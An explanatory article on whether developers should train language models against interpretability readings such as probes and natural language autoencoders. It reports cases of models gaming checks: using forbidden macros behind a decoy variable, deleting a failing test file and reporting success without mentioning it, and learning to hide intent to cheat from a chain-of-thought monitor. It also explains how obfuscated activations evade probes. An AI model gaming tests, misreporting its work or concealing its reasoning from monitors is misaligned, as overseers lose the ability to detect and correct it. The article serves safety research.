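# Training an AI model against AI-assisted readings of its internals

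## What is an AI-assisted reading of a model's internals, and how can it enter training?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The inside of a large language model consists of too many numbers for a person to inspect, so researchers build tools that turn those numbers into a score or a sentence. Many of these tools are themselves AI models or are built with the help of AI models. Developers have traditionally used them to monitor or steer a model. But the tools sometimes detect signs of cheating that don't appear in the model's text, so it is tempting to also use them in training to discourage what they detect. Researchers disagree about whether that is wise. Training a model to produce good readings may improve its behaviour, or the bad behaviour may continue where the tool no longer detects it.

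The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical report on the model, gives two examples of such a signal. In one training task, the model had to work without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable, `No_macro_used=True`, that served no purpose in the program. Its written output never mentioned a grader. Anthropic's researchers then ran a second AI model that describes internal activity in English, and its descriptions at the words of that variable included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test file. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, writing that removing a file differs from modifying one, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions referred to a grader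 at roughly a tenth of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), although the model's written output never mentioned one.

This evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic did not test whether the internal activity about grading affected what the model did. A different interpretability tool found activity during the deletion associated with knowingly breaking rules, but none specific to graders. Anthropic's researchers attribute that absence to the tool's limits.

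But suppose the automatic checker in the macro task was about to accept the script, and the developers have a report that the model is knowingly faking compliance. They could penalise the response, drop it from the training data, repair the checker, go back to an earlier copy of the model, or leave training unchanged and keep monitoring. These options differ greatly in how much they let the report influence the model.

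### Activations and the tools that read them

The target model is the model that researchers are training or selecting, and whose internals they read. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, often thousands of numbers long. These lists are its activations. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a network of three neurons. Researchers average the activations over many texts about cats, get something like [0.8, 0, 0.35], and treat that as the "cat direction". With thousands of dimensions instead of three, one activation can lie close to many such directions at once.

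A reader is any tool that takes in activations and returns a score or a description, and a reading is what it returns. The simplest reader is a probe, a small classifier for one property, such as deception. A typical probe computes

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that researchers fit to examples with and without the property, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This costs almost nothing to run. Its weakness is coverage: a probe that researchers fitted to one sort of lie may respond poorly to another.

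An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by an ordinary question, such as whether a statement is true, and add the target model's activations at the placeholder positions. In one demonstration, the target model played a game in which it hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game from the target model's activations.

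A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an NLA as two models. The verbalizer describes an activation $h$ in words, and the reconstructor uses only those words to produce an estimate $\hat{h}$ of $h$. The pair is trained to make the error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ small. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for general readers that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so a description counts as good if the activation can be recovered from it. The descriptions in the macro case came from a verbalizer. They can contain false claims, and researchers at Anthropic look for themes that recur over many tokens before they rely on any one phrase.

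### Where an assistant model comes in

An assistant model is an AI model that helps to build, write, label or judge readings. Even a plain probe may depend on one, because researchers fit the probe to examples that an assistant model may have written or sorted. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic derived an internal direction for test awareness from the difference in activations between matched prompts in which an agent does or does not recognise that it is being tested. An automated pipeline generated the prompts.

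An AI can also assist a reading by naming the parts of an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a longer list made up almost entirely of zeros, in the hope that each nonzero entry, called a feature, stands for a single concept. The features have no labels, so a person or a model has to look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and propose what it means.

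Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used assistant models at almost every stage. Claude Opus 4.5 was instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and the verbalizer learned its first descriptions from the resulting summaries. The researchers concede that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target model. In a test of the method, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out a whole audit, investigating the target model for hidden misbehaviour by questioning it and requesting readings as it saw fit. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the agent's report. In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce plans to combine much of this work in one system, an "oversight assistant". It would answer questions such as whether a model is reward hacking on a given input, that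 is, earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

The judging step matters most for training, because a standard training algorithm cannot use a paragraph of English until something turns it into a number or a decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 registered that it was being tested. They drew 50 random tokens from each response, obtained a description for each token, and had a grader model decide whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. A developer who used that yes-or-no answer in training would be training the target model against the whole process, including the grader's mistakes and the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens.

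### How reinforcement learning uses a score

Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL). The target model produces several responses to a given prompt, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the responses differ. A scoring procedure then gives each response a single number, called the reward. In a common version, the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model's weights to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. The reward doesn't specify what was good or bad about a response. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the update also changes the probability of that text.

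Over thousands of updates, a model can move far from normal writing towards whatever odd text happens to score well. Developers often restrain this with a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of its starting version. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is its starting version, and $\beta$ sets how much each unit of departure costs.

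In an invented example, developers use a reader to help score four responses to the macro task. The checker awards 1 point for a finished document, and the developers subtract a cheating probe's score from that.

| Response | Checker | Probe score | Reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes without macros | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.475 |
| Uses macros, high probe score | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
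| Uses macros, low probe score | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.375 |
| Fails, no macros | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.525 |

With the checker alone, the three finished documents would all have been at +0.25. Adding the probe makes the conspicuous cheat rarer, as the developers wanted. But it also reinforces the inconspicuous cheat almost as much as the honest solution, because the update depends only on the reward. The result of training therefore depends heavily on how often the model produces each kind of response and how hard the honest one is to find.

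### Five routes from a reading to the target model

A reading can influence the target model through a differentiated loss, a reward, the training data, a choice between models, or a change that people make after an audit. These routes are listed by how closely the reading steers the model, from most to least.

The tightest coupling puts the reader inside the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

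$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, s(h)$$

Since a probe is a simple formula, the training algorithm can use calculus to find which small change to each number in the activation would lower the probe's score, and adjust the model's weights accordingly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that this gives the model strong signals on how to break the probe. The score can fall without any change in the model's text. In the three-neuron example, the penalty pushes activations away from [0.8, 0, 0.35], and if the task still requires the concept of a cat, the model can learn to store it in another direction. A verbalizer can't be used this way directly, because it samples words, and a choice between words has no derivative. Researchers can also alter the internals themselves by adding or removing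 a concept's direction while the model learns, which Nanda counts as another use of interpretability in training. They rely on a reader to help find the direction, but they don't use a reading to grade the model.

In the table above, the reading entered training as a scalar reward or penalty. The reader scores a finished response, that score becomes part of the reward, and the algorithm does not differentiate through the reader. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) presents an RL pipeline of this type, which draws rewards from the model's internal features to reduce hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. According to a summary of the same title by Goodfire, the interpretability company the researchers work with, the probe remains usable as a monitor after training.

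A commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out that conventional reward models, the networks that score responses in ordinary RL, already amount to a probe on a final layer. The machinery is therefore not new, but a conventional reward model uses its own activations as it processes the response, while the probes discussed here use those of the target model, which is the model being trained.

Nanda expected the engineering to deter laboratories, since they would have to run the probe during sampling or pass every response through the model a second time. A commenter replied that the work would take a few days at most. Verbalizers generate about 500 tokens per activation, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, so a full reading of a 2,000-token response would take about a million tokens. They call reading every token of a production RL run infeasible, but a developer could still read a small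 sample of tokens from each response.

Developers who use a reader in the loss or the reward must also decide whether to freeze it or retrain it as the target model changes. Retraining keeps the reader up to date, but it worries Nanda more than freezing does, because training then pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind rather than to a single frozen one.

Readings can also influence training less directly, through the data. Developers can run a reader over candidate training examples and remove or rewrite the ones it flags. If those examples are the target model's own responses, and the model then trains on the ones that remain, the filter works like a reward with two values, and several rounds of it come close to RL. Readings can also help developers find faults in the data to repair. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian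 or another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it, in one transcript even before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. They suspected faulty training data, and a search turned up foreign prompts that had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language. This mismatch is visible without a reader, so correcting it doesn't reward the model for producing clean readings.

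Goodfire proposes a more ambitious use of data, which it calls intentional design, in which interpretability tools would shape what a model learns from each example. Its stated principle is to avoid working against what the training process teaches. Such a method would be closely tied to the model's learning, more like a reward than a one-off repair.

Selection uses the reader to choose between models without changing the training updates. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may train several runs with different settings. They can apply the reader to each and keep the one with the fewest signs of cheating. A choice among eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits of information ($\log_2 8 = 3$), while an RL run uses a score for every response. But selection pushes in the same direction as RL, because between two checkpoints that cheat equally often,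 it favours the one whose cheating the reader misses.

The least direct way for a reading to enter training is through people, who read the results of an audit, argue about what they mean, and change the training recipe. They might change the wording of a task, the mix of data, or, in the macro case, the checker, which ought to look for macros in the file itself. Anthropic used NLAs in the audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before their release. Automated tools can narrow down what people have to read. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the Mythos Preview system card, one pipeline flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile.

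People can also question a reading before acting on it. In one test, researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, and a separate method supported their view that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out. An automatic penalty on mentions of deception would still have punished the response. Human judgement does not entirely remove the pressure on the readings, because a team that keeps revising its training recipe until the readings show no problems is also selecting on them, but more slowly.

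For this reason, some researchers would use interpretability only for audits and keep it out of training. A held-out monitor is a reader that developers use only to check the result, never in training or selection.

### Three outcomes behind one falling score

If a developer trains a model against a reader and the training appears to work, the reader's score falls. In the best case, it falls because the behaviour has gone away. Given the macro task again, the model would then finish it by permitted means or state that it cannot.

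The writing may have changed instead. The model still uses macros but surrounds them with comments that present macros as an approved way to edit the file, and the reader gives a low score to the activations this text produces. This is an obfuscated policy ("policy" is the RL term for how a model chooses what to write). The model's internal encoding of cheating can be unchanged. If researchers feed the new text to the starting version of the model, the reader gives a low score there too.

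The activations may instead have become obfuscated, while the script still contains the same macros and the same empty variable. The starting version's activations on that text would still trigger the reader, but the trained version's no longer do. One training run can produce both kinds of evasion, so researchers need to compare the two versions of the model on identical text to tell which occurred.

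Any kind of training can change how a model encodes a concept, even if it does not penalise the model for what a reader finds in its activations. This side effect, called representation drift, may make a probe fitted before training less accurate. If a probe fails after a model is trained against it, that is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused the failure, unless the researchers also trained a comparison model without the penalty.

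Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people optimise it, gives a general reason to distrust the falling score. Telling the outcomes apart requires other evidence. In the macro task, anyone can open the file and look for macros. An unspoken motive can't be checked that way, so the evidence has to come from a held-out monitor. It is uncertain whether such a monitor could provide it. Nanda says he does not know whether training against a probe would also break a somewhat different reader, such as an activation oracle, or whether a new probe fitted after training would work.

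## Why might training against a reading make it useless?

Researchers most need a reader when the model's text shows no sign of cheating, as with the empty variable in the macro task. The main argument against training on readings is that the model may keep cheating in ways the reader no longer detects.

### The argument for abstaining

Suppose developers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reader detects an intention to cheat. People debating this method usually call what the reader detects "bad thoughts", meaning activations that accompany bad behaviour, whether or not the model experiences anything. The penalty shrinks if the model has fewer bad thoughts, but also if it has just as many in a form the reader is worse at detecting. This first premise is hard to dispute, since no existing reader catches everything.

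The second premise is that training treats the two cases alike. In the table for the macro task, the cheat with a low probe score earned almost as much reward as the honest solution. The third premise is that the task still rewards the bad behaviour. A script with macros still passes the checker, so any form of cheating that escapes the penalty continues to earn reward. Training will then strengthen whichever alternative with a low probe score the model finds more easily and with less loss of task reward.

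To conclude that this alternative is the disguised cheat, we need a fourth premise, that disguise is easier for training to produce than good behaviour. Most of the serious disagreement is about this premise. If it is true, the developers still have a model that cheats, but they can no longer use the reading to detect it. They may not notice, because they were hoping to see the score fall.

Training against a reading can make it useless even if the model doesn't want to deceive anyone. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the argument in terms of natural selection. Training against the reader removes the bad behaviours it detects, while further training for ability produces new ones. As this cycle repeats, the bad behaviours that remain are those the reader misses. A commenter on another blog imagined aliens who conquer the earth,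 scan people's brains for disloyalty and execute anyone who fails. After ten thousand years, human brains would look loyal on the scanner, even though nobody had ever decided to fool it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its best-known early form in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He summed this up as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He was writing about systems more intelligent than people and offered no experiment. He also wrote that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a stronger system that isn't, which is one reason a developer might be tempted to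 train on readings.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). A model produces an output X by a method M, and developers analyse M with a technique T. They may train on X, but never on M or T, because T is how they find out that the model is misbehaving. People now apply the name to almost any use of interpretability in training. Mowshowitz ends his own passage less absolutely, saying that the "bits of optimization pressure" from T are precious and that developers should use them wisely. This seems to allow limited use of T in training. On this view, each use of a reader to steer a model makes the reader somewhat less reliable, so developers should save such uses for when they most need them.

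Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls the argument "100% right" for language models in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He adds that the same question arises with any type of reader if its rating helps determine the reward. The reader could be a probe, or a team of people who stop the model at every step, study its activations for a week and rate them for scheming from 0 to 10.

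Byrnes nevertheless defends research on one arrangement, which he thinks the human brain uses. People feel compassion when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward. He thinks the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them by different rules. In his account, the reward changes what a person wants but does not directly change the beliefs it was based on, so learning from the reward cannot directly corrupt the reading. Current language models do not separate beliefs and desires in this way.

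He later added a correction that limits this defence. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers an anti-deception probe and one that doesn't. The reward would not create the second plan, but if the system happened to carry it out once, the reward would make the system more likely to use it again. A plan that only partly evades the probe could also lead to one that evades it fully.

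### The mathematics of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who stated an early version of it in 1975 in work on monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Some of these mechanisms do much more harm than others.

The regressional kind needs nothing but noise. Let $V$ be what developers want, say the honesty of a response, and let $U$ be the score they can measure, with

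$$U = V + \varepsilon$$

where $V$ and the error $\varepsilon$ are independent and both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero. Then among all responses with the score $u$, the average true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

This follows from splitting $V$ into a multiple of $U$, $kU$, and a remainder uncorrelated with $U$, which requires $k = \mathrm{Cov}(V,U)/\mathrm{Var}(U)$. Because the error is independent of $V$, the covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(V)$, and the variance of $U$ is the sum in the denominator. Since $V$ and $U$ are jointly Gaussian, the remainder is also independent of $U$. It therefore averages zero whatever the score is, so the average of $V$ at a score of $u$ is $ku$.

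If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 3 has an expected true value of only 1.5, so half of its apparent merit is luck. Selecting for high scores still helps, though. If both variances are 1, the true values of responses that score 3 have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, and fewer than 2 in 100 are below average. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone, which is crude but better than drafting at random. It also describes this form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows the two variances can shrink the scores accordingly.

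Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same formula and noted that if this were the only problem, a higher score would always mean a higher expected true value. In their experiments, they used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs, then optimised a language model's responses against the smaller models. As a smaller model's score rose, the large model's score rose to a peak and then fell, which showed that this was not the only problem.

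One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, that is, a measure of how far the optimisation has moved the responses, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty). The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Having chosen the formula on data up to $n = 1{,}000$, Gao and colleagues tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, and it held.

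They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes responses beyond the range where the score was accurate. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score length highly and then gives high scores to absurdly long answers. Larger reward models were more robust. In their setup, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

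A fall is possible even in the simple model of value plus error if the error is not Gaussian. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The very highest scores are then due to enormous errors.

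In these calculations, errors come from a fixed distribution, but a model in training can change which errors occur. Purely random error does little harm in reinforcement learning. If a reader added an independent coin flip to every reward, the flips would cancel out over thousands of updates, and the average update would still point towards better behaviour. The model can only learn to exploit errors that correlate with some feature of the response. If a reader regularly gives low suspicion scores to cheats surrounded by reassuring comments, training will teach the model to write such comments.

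An invented calculation shows how large the effect can be. Return to the rewards in the macro task: 0.9 for an honest solution, 0.8 for a cheat with a low probe score, 0.1 for a cheat with a high one. Leave out the failures and suppose that the starting model produces these in 1%, 5% and 94% of its responses. When training maximises reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy has a known form:

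$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Each response's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the result is as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1% | 35% |
| Cheat, low probe score | 5% | 64% |
| Cheat, high probe score | 94% | 1% |
| Average probe score | 0.86 | 0.17 |
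| Actual rate of cheating | 99% | 65% |

Training reduces the average probe score by four fifths but cheating by only a third. A developer who looked just at the probe would think the problem was nearly solved. The probe gave a high score to 95% of instances of cheating before training and to fewer than 2% afterwards, although neither the probe nor the way the model encodes cheating had changed.

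In the fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, the model manipulates the measure as part of a strategy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in 2022, because their models were too weak, and they cautioned that their formulas might break down once models became able to do it. A model with this ability could search for the reader's blind spots instead of finding them by chance.

### The experiment with written reasoning

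The current worry comes mostly from an experiment on chains of thought rather than activations. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model earned reward when its code passed a set of tests, and it found ways to get the reward without doing the work, such as making the program exit before all the tests had run or raising an exception that caused the environment to skip them. It often stated the plan openly in its chain of thought.

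Baker and colleagues had a second, weaker model, GPT-4o, look for cheating. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read both the reasoning and the actions, but only 60% when it could read just the actions.

Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict on the reasoning to the reward, which is what the argument for abstaining warns against. With a modest amount of training, the resulting models were more capable and cheated less than models trained without the penalty. With more training, the model learned to leave its intention to cheat out of the chain of thought. It still cheated at a significant rate, but the monitor no longer caught it. They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", forgoing the improvement from the penalty to keep the reasoning informative.

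The early gain and the later failure are both part of the result, and together they fit Gao and colleagues' curve, on which optimisation helps for a while and then does harm. Developers would have trouble telling when the harm begins, because the monitor's score looks good both before and after the peak. Here researchers could still count the cheating in the code itself, which they could not do for an unspoken motive.

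The experiment applied the penalty deliberately and persistently, but a later accident provides evidence about weaker pressure. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI mistakenly gave its graders, the models that score responses, access to the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's tests found no clear loss in how well a monitor could use the models' reasoning, though they could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

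Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the faulty grader had handled 1.5% of the trajectories, meaning complete records of the model's attempts at a task. At Anthropic, similar mistakes had exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. (In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this.)

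The review describes a case that OpenAI's published tests would have missed. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in one of every thousand trajectories that the faulty grader handled, and the grader penalized only those, or about 15 trajectories in a million overall. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed readable, so a general readability score would not change. Redwood puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. The small share of trajectories is not enough reason to dismiss it, because commercial training runs are so large that a tiny fraction of one may be larger than most entire academic experiments.

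Not training against the reasoning does not guarantee that it stays informative. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, jacob_drori, lukemarks and colleagues (2025) found that training against a monitor that checks only outputs can also make the chain of thought less revealing. Redwood considers this spillover, and the practice of training new models on text from older ones, quite possibly more important than the accidental grading. Mowshowitz's rule does not cover either problem because it permits unrestricted training on outputs.

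### From written reasoning to activations

Part of the OpenAI result also applies to readings of a model's internals. The verdict of the monitor, GPT-4o, reached the model only as a number in the reward, and training still produced concealment even though the algorithm did not differentiate through GPT-4o. A penalty from a probe or a verbalizer can enter the reward in the same way, and it too can produce an obfuscated policy.

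A model can keep incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought more easily than out of its activations. A chain of thought is text that the model samples, so every training update acts directly on the probability of an incriminating sentence. The model may perform almost as well without that sentence, because it does not need to write down every step it computes. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post noted that models often multiply correctly when told to reply with only the answer. Activations are the computation, so whatever leads a model to cheat must be present in them in some form. Evading a reader of activations therefore requires obfuscated activations or an obfuscated policy.

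A probe could miss a concept that moves to another direction or, as *The Story So Far* adds, spreads over many. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that harmful behaviour can coexist with harmless-looking activations, though the evasion made the model perform worse on a complex task, writing database queries. However, ordinary training may not produce such activations, and Baker and colleagues' experiment provides no evidence on whether it does.

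Developers can also lose more by training against a chain of thought, because people can read it themselves. Once the revealing sentence has gone, even a better monitor can't recover the information from the text. Activations were never legible to people, and if training has only moved a concept, researchers may be able to find it again with a new probe. But a developer who puts a probe into the loss applies far more precise pressure than anything in the OpenAI experiment.

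### When disguise costs more than good behaviour

The most important reply to the argument for abstaining is that its fourth premise may be false, even though its logic is sound. Whether a penalty makes the reader useless depends on whether the feature being read is harder to disguise than the behaviour is to give up. If it is, training will mostly remove the behaviour.

The formula for the best policy makes the comparison exact. Write $p_h$ and $p_c$ for the starting probabilities of an honest solution and of a cheat that the reader misses, and $r_h$ and $r_c$ for their rewards. After training, their odds are

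$$\log \frac{p^*_h}{p^*_c} = \log \frac{p_h}{p_c} + \frac{r_h - r_c}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right depends on which of the two the starting model produces more often, and the second on which earns more reward. In the invented example, undetected cheats were five times as common as honest solutions at the start, and this outweighed their slightly lower reward. Changing either term can change the outcome, even with the same reader. If the starting shares are swapped, so that honest solutions make up 5% and undetected cheats 1%, training ends with 93% honest solutions. If the shares stay as they were but disguise interferes with the work, lowering the undetected cheat's reward from 0.8 to 0.5, honest solutions reach 89%.

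The example also shows how training that favours honest solutions can come to favour cheating. A cheat with a probe score of 0.05 would earn 0.95, more than the honest solution. If the model ever found one, a weaker KL penalty would make the model produce it more often. This is one possible explanation for why the penalty in the OpenAI experiment could first help and later fail. Training would first remove the conspicuous cheats, but if it continued, it could find and amplify rare responses that earn more than the honest ones.

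The reply is stronger for some behaviours than for others. A model that states falsehoods can often admit ignorance instead, which it already knows how to do. In the hiring example from *The Story So Far*, developers penalise a model for using the concept of race, hoping to make its decisions fair. If they also reward it for matching past decisions in which race played a part, the concept remains useful, and the model can easily avoid a simple probe for it. For the same reason, the reply would also be weak for resistance to being shut down, in a model that had learned that staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

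A reading isn't necessarily safe to train on just because it rests on something the model can't do without. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that compassion might be robust for this reason, since an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that when a model evades a reader, the model can still have and use the accurate picture, even though the reader no longer detects it. Similarly, a model may need the concept of deception to understand many of the novels in its training data, but it doesn't have to store that concept where a previously fitted probe will look. Evasion only requires breaking the link between the concept and the reader, which may hurt the model's performance far less than losing the concept would.

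Byrnes allows that interpretability might one day be thorough enough to catch every problematic thought, but he calls this a long shot. A less demanding approach is to arrange training so that being readable helps the model succeed. Another commenter on his essay pointed to experiments in which a model learns by revising its written instructions while its weights stay fixed. The instructions only work if the model can understand them, so people can probably read them too, at least while they remain in ordinary English. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes something similar for chains of thought. Developers use sampled responses and their rewards to infer a description of what the reward favours, then train the model to state that description in its reasoning. If the description is right, discussing the reward openly helps the model earn it, so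 training encourages the model to mention the reward when it would normally discourage this.

Outside such arrangements, developers have to find out which alternative is easier for the model to learn for the property they care about, and results for one property may not transfer to another. OpenAI ran experiments to judge how much grading it takes to distort a chain of thought, using properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. In nearly all of them, it graded more samples than the accidental grading had affected. Redwood Research found this compelling for those properties. But a model might stop mentioning a misaligned goal after much less grading than it would take to change a confident tone, since such mentions are rare and the task doesn't depend on them.

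## Does the training algorithm push a model to disguise its activations?

Penalizing a model based on a reading of its activations can lower the reader's score by changing what the model writes or how it encodes what it writes. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms calculate only how to change the writing. If developers put the probe in the loss instead of the reward, training also calculates how to change the activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. This difference can be derived with calculus, and experiments largely support it. It does not make a penalty in the reward safe, because a model's activations also change for other reasons.

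### The two terms of the gradient

Suppose developers want to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y) - \lambda\, s(h_\theta(y))\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the task reward for response $y$, $s(h_\theta(y))$ is the probe's score on the target model's activations as it processes that response, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The weights enter this expression twice. They determine the probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ of each response, and they also determine the activations $h_\theta(y)$ that go with it.

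Training follows the gradient, which is the list of slopes of $J$ with respect to every weight. To find it, write the average as a sum over all possible responses and apply the product rule:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y)\,\big[R(y) - \lambda\, s(h_\theta(y))\big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla s(h_\theta(y))$$

Nobody can add up every possible response, but $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so both sums are averages that a sample can estimate:

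$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - \lambda\, s(h_\theta(y)))\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{text term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla s(h_\theta(y))\big]}_{\text{activation term}}$$

The text term makes well-rewarded responses more likely and others less likely. The activation term lowers the probe's score by changing the activations on a given response, without changing the response itself. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) derived the general formula for the gradient of an average score when the same parameters affect both what is sampled and how it is scored, in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. They pointed out that the text term needs only the value of the score, while the activation term needs its derivative.

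For the simple probe $s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, that derivative is

$$\nabla s(h_\theta(y)) = s(1-s)\left(\frac{\partial h_\theta(y)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} w$$

The activation term contains the probe's direction $w$, so an update that includes this term directly pushes activations away from the direction that the probe measures. The text term affects activations only indirectly, by favouring responses whose activations already have a low probe score.

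### Why standard algorithms leave out the activation term

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO. Once every response in a batch has a reward, the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

where $A_i$ is the reward for response $y_i$ relative to the average. By this stage the probe's score is just part of the stored number $A_i$. The algorithm treats it as a constant, so its derivative is zero and only the text term remains. PPO and GRPO add refinements, such as a limit on how far one batch can move the model, but these don't differentiate through the probe either. Nor does a KL penalty, which depends on the probabilities of the tokens.

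Omitting the activation term makes no difference with an ordinary reward. Whether a program passes its tests depends on the program, not on the weights of the model that wrote it, so the term is zero. It can be nonzero only when the reader examines the model being trained, and standard code omits it by default in that case.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, prove that for policy-gradient methods, a probe penalty gives the model an incentive to find obfuscated policies but no direct incentive to obfuscate its activations. Their proof assumes that each response receives a scalar reward and that the algorithm never differentiates through the reward calculation. This is because all the responses in a batch come from one set of weights, so each text has only one set of activations. The algorithm can compare two texts and reinforce the one with the lower probe score,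 but it never compares two ways of encoding the same text.

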